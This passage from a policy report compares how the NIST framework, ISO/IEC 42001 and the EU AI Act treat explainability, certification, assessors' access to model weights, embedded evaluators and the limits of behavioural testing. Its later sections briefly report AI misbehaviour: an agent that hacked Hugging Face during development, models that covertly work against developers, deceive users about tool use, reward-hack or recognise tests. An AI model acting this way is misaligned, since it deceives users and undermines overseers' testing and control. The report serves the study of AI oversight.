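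It is also unclear what substantial compliance with a set of optional suggestions would involve. A company with an unexplained model could point to its tests, its descriptions for users and its MEASURE 1.1 records, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough. Skadden adds that the defence refers to the latest version of the profile. If NIST rewrote the profile's advice on explanation, companies' obligations in Texas could change without a vote in the state legislature.

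American lenders have to explain refusals whether or not they use the framework. Burt and Hall point out that two federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require notices to consumers about negative credit decisions. Bank examiners look at AI as well. The OCC (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has issued a framework for examining how banks use it, including in credit decisions. The sixteen components include testing, documentation and transparency, but none has explainability in its title. The document uses the new federal name for the technology, "Super Intelligence", but the September order behind that name leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*

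Private buyers can write the framework into their contracts too. A clause that only requires a supplier to "follow the NIST AI Risk Management Framework" does little to secure explainability or interpretability, because the supplier may choose which subcategories to follow. A bank that wants tested explanations should name MEASURE 2.9, list the actions it expects and specify how the supplier must measure fidelity.

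## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate say about a model?

A bank that doesn't want to negotiate over NIST's subcategories can ask its supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued by an independent certifier. The certifier checks the supplier's AI management system and does not certify any model. Its auditors may read a model's test reports, but they do so to check whether the supplier follows the standard and its own rules. A supplier can therefore hold a certificate without being able to explain why its credit network gave an applicant a score of 54.

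### How a company earns a certificate

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the full text of the standard, which India adopted without changes. The company first decides what its management system covers. If the company includes only its customer-service chatbot, the certificate provides no evidence about its credit network.

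Within that scope, the company must analyse the possible consequences of its risks for itself, individuals and societies, and compare the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must also assess how each system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. For the credit network, this assessment includes the effect on people who are refused loans they would have repaid.

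The company then chooses controls, which are measures that maintain or change a risk. Annex A lists 38 of them under nine objectives. The company must compare its choices with this list to check that it has left out nothing necessary, but it doesn't have to use every control and may add others. It records the necessary controls in a Statement of Applicability, along with its reasons for including or excluding controls. The company can exclude a control because its risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no outside rule requires it. RiskProfs, a training company, advises in its guide to the controls that difficulty or expense alone is not a good enough reason, though the standard doesn't expressly rule such reasons out.

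A firm that only uses other companies' AI could reasonably exclude the control on documenting design and development. Such firms do seek certification. The Australian law firm Clayton Utz obtained a certificate in June 2026 (So, 2026, *Clayton Utz secures ISO 42001 AI management certification in Australian first*), and the accountancy firm Grant Thornton Austria announced its own the same month (APA-OTS, 2026, *Verantwortungsvolle KI*).

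Managers must approve the plan for treating risks and accept the remaining risk. The company must then monitor its controls, audit itself at planned intervals, have top management review the results, and correct failures and their causes.

The outside audit follows the usual pattern for ISO management standards. Auditors first review the company's documents and readiness. They then return to interview staff and sample records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier carries out a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal.

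ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, bars companies from putting the certification mark on a product or using it to suggest that a product conforms. The developer may therefore advertise its AI management system as certified, but not its credit network.

### The controls that bear on understanding

Five controls in Annex A cover most of what a company would write down about how a system works and performs.

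| Control | What a company that adopts it must do | What the guidance suggests including |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development (A.6.2.3) | Document both, based on its objectives and specifications | Learning method, type of model, training plan, presentation of outputs |
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Define measures and the criteria for using them | Choice of test data, acceptable error rates, whether people can interpret outputs |
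| Technical documentation (A.6.2.7) | Decide what each group of readers needs and provide it | Purpose, limitations, architecture, test records |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Decide when to keep logs, at least while the system is in use | Times of use, input data, outputs outside the intended range |
| Information for users (A.8.2) | Decide what users need and provide it | Purpose, accuracy, when to override the system, harms to particular groups |

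A company can satisfy all five with facts about a model's design and evidence of its behaviour. None of them requires an account of the model's weights or activations.

The suggestions in the last column come from Annex B. Its title includes the word "normative", which usually marks the binding parts of a standard, but its opening paragraphs treat it as guidance. The company must consider the suggestions, but it may carry out a control in its own way and need not justify ignoring a suggestion.

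Some of the guidance is more demanding than the controls. The guidance on validation suggests evaluating whether people who make decisions with the system, or who are subject to its decisions, can "adequately interpret" the outputs. A developer of a lending system that followed this would test applicants as well as loan officers, whereas Article 13 of the AI Act is concerned only with deployers. The guidance on information for users says it is critical that they understand "how the system works". The European Parliament proposed a similar rule for the AI Act in 2023, but it was dropped during negotiations.

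The company also sets its own pass marks. One metric the guidance mentions is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the system's warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it catches). Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers default, and the network flags 60 borrowers, including 30 of those who default. Its precision is 30/60 = 0.5 and its recall is 30/50 = 0.6, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 0.55. A company that set a minimum of 0.5 would meet its criterion, but a company with an identical network and a minimum of 0.7 would miss its own and have to decide what to do. An auditor could therefore find more to criticise at the second company, even though its network is no worse.

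### Explainability is a possible objective

The standard's requirements and its list of controls do not mention explainability. Annex C, which is informative, lists "transparency and explainability" among eleven objectives a company might consider, and describes the lack of them as a possible source of risk. Annex B suggests considering explainability when assessing effects on individuals, when setting objectives for responsible use and, if the system requires it, when managing data. The objectives in Annex A use the word "understand" to mean that the company or its readers should understand risks, impacts, responsibilities and the role of data.

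ISO's help page makes ISO/IEC 42001 sound stricter than it is by listing "ensuring AI decisions and operations are explainable and responsible" among the standard's core components. A buyer who relied on that page might expect every certified supplier to be able to explain its model, but no clause requires this.

ISO and NIST also define explainability differently. In Annex C, it concerns explaining the important factors that influence a system's results in a way people can understand. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard whose terms apply throughout ISO/IEC 42001, defines it in nearly the same way and adds that it is meant to answer "why". NIST assigns "why" to interpretability and uses explainability for the mechanisms behind a system's operation. If the bank correctly tells an applicant that two missed payments and her debts lowered her score most, it has explained the score in ISO's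 sense but not in NIST's, because it hasn't described how the network combined those facts.

A company that adopts explainability as an objective must document and monitor it, make it measurable if practicable, and check in its internal audits whether it meets its own requirements. Suppose the developer promises that loan officers will be able to name the main facts behind 95% of refusals, but a test shows that they can do so for only 80%. The developer must then address the shortfall, and auditors can ask what it did. A competitor that never made the promise has no shortfall to address, so companies have a reason to promise little.

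### A certified company that cannot explain a score

Suppose the developer tries a feature attribution tool, which assigns each fact a share of the responsibility for a score. The tool gives different reasons for the same score on each run, so the developer abandons it. The developer records that nobody can reliably explain individual scores and judges the risk to be moderate. It tells banks to have a second officer review every score between 55 and 65, and to use the network only for loans under €10,000. Its managers accept the remaining risk, and it sets no objective for explainability.

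Nothing in the standard prevents this developer from getting a certificate. But it would still have to show the auditors a good deal:

- an assessment of how wrong refusals could harm applicants;
- the criteria it set for the network, and the test results;
- documents on the network's design, training data and limitations;
- logs from the network's use;
- the information it gives banks, including when to override a score;
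- a way for outsiders to report harm;
- evidence that its staff are competent, that it audits itself and that it corrects failures.

All the items except the first and last depend on Annex A controls. The developer could in theory exclude these controls, but it would struggle to justify doing so for a system that decides who gets credit.

The auditors could find real problems in these records. They might notice that the developer tested version 3 of the network while banks are using version 4, or that the developer investigated none of the twenty complaints it received about self-employed applicants being refused. Either finding could lead to a better network. But if the network estimates ethnic origin from postcode and occupation, and the developer never tested for this, the auditors would probably not find out.

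### What the companion documents add

Several other ISO/IEC documents cover matters that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open.

| Document | What it adds | Requirements or guidance? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989:2022 | Definitions, including explainability | Its terms apply in ISO/IEC 42001, but defining explainability does not oblige anyone to provide it |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025 | Methods for explaining models | Guidance |
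| ISO/IEC 12792:2025 | A classification of information about AI systems | A reference list, with no general duty to disclose |
| ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | Rules for bodies that certify AI management systems | Requirements for certifiers |

TS 6254 would be most useful to the developer with the unreliable tool. According to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), the document covers explanations produced after training, models with inherently interpretable components, and ways of evaluating explanations. It also covers empirical methods such as error analysis and ablation (removing part of a system to see what changes). But ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, does not refer to TS 6254, so an auditor has no basis for requiring these methods unless the company has adopted them.

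ISO/IEC 12792 could help the developer decide what to tell different readers. ISO (2025) describes it as a taxonomy that helps people identify and address the need for transparency. If two suppliers describe their systems under the same headings, a bank can compare the systems more easily and see what each supplier has left out. The standard also became a European standard in November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025).

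ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific rules to the general ones in ISO/IEC 17021-1, including rules on what auditors must know about AI. Better-qualified auditors are more likely to notice a weak test, but they still judge the company against ISO/IEC 42001, so their expertise does not make explainability a requirement.

### Which clauses match MEASURE 2.9?

NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches the outcomes in its framework to passages in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For MEASURE 2.9, under which organisations explain, validate and document a model, NIST lists four passages of guidance:

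- B.7.5, on recording where data came from;
- B.6.2.5, on deployment;
- B.6.2.7, on technical documentation;
- B.8.2, on information for users.

These fit the word "documented" well, but none describes a way to explain a model. NIST also leaves out B.6.2.4, on verification and validation, even though MEASURE 2.9 includes validation and B.6.2.4 contains the suggestion about testing whether people can interpret outputs. The three passages in Annex B that mention explainability are all one row higher, under MEASURE 2.8, which concerns risks to transparency and accountability.

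The crosswalk is a guide to related passages, so NIST may still consider an omitted passage relevant. But a certificate doesn't prove that a company has achieved MEASURE 2.9, because the company could follow all four matched passages and still have no explanation of its model to test.

### Why the European version gives no presumption of conformity

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026 "without any modification", as iTeh Standards' *Information technology* records. National standards bodies had until September to adopt it. The standard does not give companies legal protection under the AI Act, although its new name, EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, makes it easy to assume that it does.

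Smith argues in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that adoption alone proves little, because the standards bodies could theoretically adopt texts that are "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Citation in the Official Journal is what counts, and the Commission has cited EN 18286 but not EN ISO/IEC 42001. The contents list of EN ISO/IEC 42001 also lacks the annex that would match its clauses to the Act.

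The European Commission explains that it requested a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not align with the quality management system the Act requires. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, by the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, argues that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Standards for the Act must also address individual products and set clear requirements. Documents that contain only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, which would exclude a catalogue of methods like TS 6254.

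The criticism about objectives is only partly fair to ISO/IEC 42001, which requires companies to assess consequences for individuals and societies. But the company decides how much harm to others is acceptable, and the standard sets no limit. The developer of the credit network could decide that wrongly refusing one self-employed applicant in ten is tolerable.

The Act affects how companies apply the standard. A certified company must commit to meeting applicable requirements, and from December 2027 those will include Article 13 for a provider of credit-scoring systems. The provider could then hardly justify excluding the control on information for users. However, ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a management system audit is not an audit of legal compliance, so certification does not establish that the provider's instructions for use satisfy Article 13.

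An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act, so a company with only that certificate must demonstrate compliance itself. It can reuse much of its work, since its design records, test reports and logs will help it complete the technical documentation under Annex IV. The Joint Research Centre also thought that new European standards could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

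### How much is the certificate worth as evidence?

The certificate is most useful to a buyer who would otherwise have only the supplier's word. An independent auditor has checked that the company assigns responsibility for its AI, considers who could be harmed and keeps records, and will return to check again. A year of consistent logs, complaints and corrections is harder to fake than a written policy. These records also matter after something goes wrong, because investigators can't reconstruct a test that nobody documented.

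The company chooses the scope, the acceptable risks, most of the controls and the pass marks, so two certificates may represent very different levels of care. The company also pays the certifier, so the certifier has some reason to avoid losing it as a client. Because explainability is optional, a certificate alone is almost no evidence that anyone has case, predictive or mechanistic understanding of a model. It is better evidence of operational understanding, since a company that documents a system's purpose, limits and error rates probably knows how to use it.

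Some suppliers encourage buyers to treat the certificate as a substitute for their own review. In October 2026, Aventra Group, a technology company in Malaysia, announced that its certified framework lets clients "entirely bypass" supplier reviews that can last months (LiveNews.co.nz, *Among the Giants*, 2026). A bank could reasonably skip questions about whether a certified supplier has an AI policy or trains its staff. But it would be unwise to skip the whole review, because the certifier never checked whether the credit network suits the bank's own customers.

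The bank can learn more by asking for the documents behind the certificate. It can check the scope to see whether the supplier's management system covers the credit network, and the Statement of Applicability to see which controls the supplier left out and why. It should also ask for the criteria the supplier set for the network and the results of testing against them. The supplier must make its necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so a bank that wants all of this should require it in the purchase contract.

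## What evidence do assessors accept, and may they look inside the model?

Assessors under the AI Act work mainly from a provider's documents, data and test results. Some can also obtain the trained model, usually only after other checks have proved insufficient, but the Act does not require them to work out what happens inside it. Providers assess most Annex III systems, including the bank's credit network, before sale without an outside assessor. ISO auditors check how a company manages its AI, and the NIST framework has no assessor. Since October 2026, two leading developers have given outside evaluators more access than any of the three frameworks requires.

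### Internal control: the provider assesses itself

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, use a procedure called internal control. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* page lists the checks that the developer of the credit network would have to make:

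- It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
- It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the network meets the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.
- It verifies that its design and development process, and its monitoring of the network after sale, match the documentation.

The last check could catch an error in the documentation before a bank relies on it. For example, the documentation might state that the network was trained on loans from 2018 to 2024, while the training records show that the developer left out 2020 because of the pandemic.

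Annex VI doesn't specify what evidence is good enough. The developer has the weights and can study them, but it can also complete all three checks by reading its own test reports. No outsider has to agree with its conclusion before the sale, although an authority may challenge it later.

This puts a lot of trust in the developer, since the same company builds the network, tests it and judges the results. If internal control works badly, the Commission can require assessment by a notified body for hiring, credit scoring and the other uses in points 2 to 8. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The Commission can also update both procedures "in light of technical progress", so it could add a check on model internals if techniques for examining them became reliable.

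A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. But if a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned in advance and recorded in the technical documentation don't count as substantial modifications. An assessment may therefore cover weights that did not exist when the provider carried it out.

### What a notified body inspects

Notified bodies mainly assess biometric systems (point 1 of Annex III), which include systems for remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people into categories. Providers of these systems may choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where applicable, common specifications (the Commission's substitute for such standards). The only harmonised standard so far covers quality management. If no standard or specification covers accuracy, transparency and the other requirements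 by December 2027, these providers will have to use a notified body. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

Medical devices and other Annex I products follow the assessment procedure in their own safety laws. The amended Article 43, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives notified bodies that assess the AI in these products the same powers over data, tests and trained models. Including a high-risk AI system in a product does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body.

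Suppose a company sells call centres software that judges from callers' voices whether they are angry. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, its assessment would go as follows:

1. The company applies to a notified body of its choice and submits its technical documentation and quality management documents. It declares that it has not made the same application elsewhere.
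2. The notified body assesses the quality management system.
3. It examines the technical documentation. Where relevant and necessary, it gets full access to the data the company used for training, validation and testing.
4. It may require more evidence or further tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
5. If all of this is still not enough, it can request access to the trained model.
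6. It issues a certificate, or refuses one and gives detailed reasons.
7. It audits the company periodically after certification, and may test the software again.

The fourth step may matter most in practice. Suppose the company reports that its software is right on 92% of calls from native speakers and 78% of calls from people with foreign accents, but it tested only 60 recordings from the second group. The margin of error for the 78% figure is about ten percentage points, so the true figure could be between 68% and 88%. The notified body could ask for a larger test or run one itself. With 2,000 recordings, the margin would shrink to about two points.

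### When may a notified body have the weights?

The notified body can have access to the trained model only if it needs this to assess conformity, has exhausted "all other reasonable means" and found them insufficient, and gives reasons for its request. The access covers "the training and trained models", including the "relevant parameters", subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets. The word "parameters" is vague in Annex IV, but here it almost certainly means weights, because the parameters belong to a trained model.

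With a copy of the software, the notified body could run its tests on its own computers, and the company wouldn't see which recordings it used. The results would still be behavioural evidence. The notified body could also look for mechanistic evidence, such as a pattern in the activations that varies with the caller's accent. Annex VII permits both uses of the weights but requires neither. To refuse a certificate, the notified body would have to show that the software did not meet one of the Act's requirements, such as accuracy or the quality of training data; finding such a pattern or failing to understand the network would not be enough on its own.

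A notified body may also be able to get mechanistic evidence without having the weights. Annex VII does not limit the kind of "further evidence" the body may require at the fourth step, so it could ask the company to analyse its own model's activations and provide the results. The strict conditions apply only to the notified body's own access to the model. The company could object that the analysis was unnecessary for a proper assessment, and that objection would be fairly strong given the current state of the techniques.

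Examining the weights last makes sense because they are among a company's most valuable secrets, and because the Act's requirements mostly concern how a system performs and what people can do with it, which an assessor can usually check from outside. But the rule requires a notified body to show that every less intrusive method has failed before it can look inside the model. Notified bodies also have a commercial reason not to request access, because providers choose among them and may avoid one known for requesting it.

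### Source code and explanations for the authorities

Once a system is on the market, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it. If a bank uses the system for lending, the authority is normally the bank's financial supervisor. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, these authorities have full access to the provider's documentation and data sets where this is relevant and necessary for their work.

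An authority can obtain source code only if it makes a reasoned request and meets two conditions. It must need the code to assess conformity, and tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation must have been "exhausted or proved insufficient". The second condition is slightly easier to meet than the rule for notified bodies, which must show both that they exhausted the other means and that those means were insufficient.

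Source code reveals little about what a neural network has learned. The code describes the network's layers and how the developer trained it, while the weights are normally stored in a separate file. The supervisor could learn from the credit network's code that it has two layers of 100 units, but not how it uses an applicant's postcode. Article 74 does not mention trained models or parameters, although Annex VII does. An authority might argue that "source code" includes the weights, or rely on its separate powers under the EU's general market surveillance regulation, which Article 74 leaves intact.

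The AI Office has a broader power over the AI systems it supervises directly. Under Article 75a, which the Digital Omnibus added, it may order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". If the developer of a large language model also sold its own CV-ranking tool based on that model, the AI Office could use this power and could fine the company for refusing or for giving a misleading answer.

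This is the closest the Act comes to a duty to explain a system to a regulator, but Article 75a does not specify how deep the explanation must go. The company could describe its training data, its instructions to the model and its test results. If the AI Office asked why the model ranked one applicant above another, the company might truthfully answer that it did not know, and the article does not require anyone to do the research needed to find out.

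### What the AI Office can demand from developers of general-purpose models

The AI Office can also evaluate general-purpose models directly, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It can do this to check whether a developer complies with the Act, if the information it has already requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It may question the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before asking for access.

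Article 92 mentions access through an API (a connection over which other software can use the model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out what this can include:

- the model's weights;
- the infrastructure on which the model runs;
- access to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model;
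- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The third item seems to cover recording a model's activations and changing some of them to see what happens. The Commission can ask for weights without first exhausting other methods, as long as the access is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing, which matters if the developer could otherwise learn the test questions.

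EU officials have a clearer right to the weights of a large language model than to the weights of a network that decides who gets a loan. Even for the language model, the rules cover only access and don't require evaluators to use interpretability methods or the developer to explain what the weights do.

The authorities have had little chance to show how they would treat mechanistic evidence. The high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027, so no notified body has had to decide whether such evidence can support a mandatory certificate. The AI Office has also not finished its inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

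### Which artefacts does each framework recognise?

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor also reads documents, interviews staff and samples records, but has no legal power to demand a model. If a company's own procedures required it to study its network's activations every year, the auditor could check that it had done so, but would not normally judge whether the study was right. Bodies that certify products rather than management systems follow a separate standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The catalogue entry for iTeh Standards' technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* lists both this standard and the one for management system auditors.

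Under the NIST framework, an organisation judges its own evidence. Others may examine it later, such as a customer whose contract refers to the framework, or a Texas court deciding whether the organisation qualifies for the safe harbour.

The table below compares six kinds of evidence. A model card is a short summary of a model's purpose, performance and limitations. A circuit analysis identifies internal components that together produce a behaviour. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to test whether the credit network's activations contain information about an applicant's ethnic origin.

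"Named" means a framework or its guidance mentions the artefact, or something very close to it, without requiring it. "Permitted" means broader wording covers the artefact. No framework forbids any of the six artefacts.

| Artefact | AI Act (high-risk systems) | NIST framework | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | Required, dated and signed | Named | Named in guidance |
| Model card | Permitted; most of its usual contents required | Permitted; most of its usual contents suggested | Permitted |
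| Log | Required | Named | Required if the company adopts the control |
| Feature attribution report | Permitted, as an interpretation tool | Named | Permitted, if explainability is an objective |
| Circuit analysis | Permitted, as further evidence | Permitted, under the definition of explainability | Not mentioned |
| Probe result | Permitted, as further evidence | Permitted; analysis of embeddings is named | Not mentioned |

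A provider that submits a circuit analysis cannot be sure that an assessor will find it persuasive, or even be able to check it. A test report is easier to judge because the assessor can repeat the test. To repeat a circuit analysis, the assessor would need the weights, specialist staff and agreed criteria for a successful result.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Outsiders who see inside the most capable models mostly do so by agreement with the developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates such models, ran a pilot in early 2026 on the risks of the AI agents that developers use internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including to raw chains of thought.

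Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have too often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, because that incident happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model, which testers can't check by prompting the finished product. Apollo carries out external evaluations, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

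In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. It hopes this will narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

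*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR will publish its assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

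One of those categories is information about model architecture. This could limit what METR publishes about a model's internals, because a circuit analysis usually has to state which layers and components do what, and other researchers would have trouble checking it without those details. But METR's task is to assess risk, and it can do much of that from records, conversations and tests without explaining how the model computes its answers.

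### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI gives assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

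| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning rewards in unintended ways) | Six weeks on site |
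| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings published |

Only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has an assignment that explicitly concerns model internals. Its researchers will analyse OpenAI's models with Goodfire's software and report mainly to OpenAI's staff, who will use the findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz says this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he welcomes the extra help. The arrangement may well make the models safer, but it does less to give a regulator or a customer independent evidence of how they work.

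The other three have more clearly independent tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings for the public as well as for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable.

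Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as the system's logs, before publishing this. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited Apollo's conclusions.

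OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers think OpenAI's safety programme falls far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agrees, but credits OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors.

Neither company had an established practice to follow. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a separate partnership in September, notes that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to verify or falsify. That would bring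 the work closer to a conformity assessment, but the developer would write the claims, whereas the AI Act sets the requirements for high-risk systems.

These agreements could also complicate the AI Office's search for experts. When the Commission appoints an independent expert to evaluate a general-purpose model, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with the model's developer, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts do not automatically exclude METR, Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire, but the people with the most experience of examining these models from inside may find it hardest to show that they are independent of the developers.

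## What can behavioural evaluation show?

Tests are the main evidence about models under all three frameworks. They suit assessors because each test has a metric, a threshold and a procedure that others can repeat without access to the model's weights.

Tests that find no problems rule out fewer problems than it might seem. They also support a prediction about real use only if they resemble that use and the model behaves the same way when it is being tested. Recent studies of large language models give reasons to doubt both conditions.

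### The main kinds of test

| Test | What the bank might do | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Score 10,000 old applications and compare the results with who repaid | Operational understanding: overall accuracy |
| Subgroup error rates | Repeat the comparison for self-employed applicants only | Operational understanding: where the system fails |
| Robustness test | Lower every income by 10% and count the extra refusals | Predictive understanding, for changes like the one tested |
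| Red-teaming | Pay people to invent false applications that score above 60 | Operational understanding: ways to make the system fail |
| Monitoring after release | Compare each year's scores with later repayments | Operational understanding, and a check on earlier predictions |

A red team can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary use, because the testers deliberately try to cause it. Benchmarks measure a rate, but only for the tasks they contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that benchmark questions often leak into training data. A model may then score well because it was trained on the answers.

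Tests can also give some case understanding. The bank can change an applicant's facts one at a time until her score passes 60. None of these tests provides mechanistic understanding, because two models can give identical outputs for different reasons. Barez and colleagues point out that one model may use a sound method and the other a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

### What 3,000 clean tests prove

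Suppose the bank wants to know whether an applicant's postcode alone can decide her application. It changes only the postcode on 3,000 past applications and finds that no score crosses the pass mark of 60. This doesn't prove that postcode alone can never decide an application.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

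(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the bank then scores a million applications, a failure rate within that bound could mean up to about 1,000 failures. The real number may be zero, but the bank would need 3 million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

The bound is looser for small groups. If only 150 of the 3,000 applications came from self-employed people, the bound for them is 3/150, or 2%. It is also looser if the tests are not independent. If the bank tests 1,000 applications in three nearly identical versions each, it may learn little more than it would from 1,000 tests.

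Developers with far more data face the same limit. OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a test of 1 million. The formula above gives about a 10% chance of seeing it at least once.

All these figures assume that the tests are a fair sample of real use and that the model behaves the same in testing as in real use. If either assumption is false, the true failure rate can be far above 3/n, however many tests the bank runs.

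### When tests do not resemble real use

A recession is the obvious danger for the credit network. If the developer tested it on loans made in good years, even 100,000 tests without a failure would provide little evidence of how it handles applicants whose incomes have just collapsed.

Williams and colleagues measured how well tests run before model releases at OpenAI predicted which kinds of misbehaviour would become more or less common afterwards. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving users about tool use.

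OpenAI's usual tests included a set of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. For categories of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half, these tests predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance. For their own method, "deployment simulation", the researchers took real conversations with the previous model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. This method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time for the same categories.

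The difficult prompts were still useful for finding failures, but they were a poor guide to how often failures occur because they were unusual examples of real use. A provider that reports only its results on hard cases may therefore mislead an assessor about whether a new version is safer.

Simulation did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although it did better on most categories whose rates changed substantially. For one behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, the method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the live system, rather than to changes in what users asked. An assessor should therefore ask how closely the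 test set-up matched the live system, as well as where the test questions came from.

Outside assessors have a harder task because they rarely have recent customer data. When the researchers instead used a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations, their predictions of which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time. That is some evidence, but a notified body could hardly refuse a certificate based on it.

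### When the model can recognise a test

The credit network cannot distinguish a test from a real application, because both consist of the same forty facts. A large language model takes text as input, and test prompts often differ recognisably from prompts in real use. Researchers call a model's ability to tell them apart "evaluation awareness".

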